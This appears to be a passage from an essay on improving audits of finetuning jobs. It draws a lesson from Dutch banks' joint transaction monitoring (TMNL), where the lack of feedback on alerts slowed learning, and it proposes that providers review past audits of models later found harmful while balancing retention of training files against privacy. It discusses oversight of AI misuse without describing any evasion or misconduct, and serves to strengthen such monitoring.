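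Checks improve fastest when somebody finds out which decisions were wrong. Banks are badly placed to learn this, and TMNL made it harder. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* reports that each bank was to investigate TMNL's alerts on its own and not send back the results, because of privacy law and the danger of tipping off suspects. TMNL would therefore not learn from the banks which alerts had been useful. Feedback can also encourage the people doing the work. Gara and colleagues cite research from Malaysia in which showing banks that the reporting system was effective could by itself improve compliance.

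A finetuning provider can do much better because it runs both the audit and the finished model. If users complain about a model six months later, the provider can look up what the audit found, work out why it missed the problem and test the improved check on old jobs. It needs the training file to do this properly, but customers have good reasons not to want their files kept for years. The provider could compromise by keeping the audit report and deleting the file after a fixed period, unless the customer agrees to longer storage. It could then study confirmed harmful jobs until their files are deleted, and ask honest customers whose models had gone wrong for permission to keep theirs longer.
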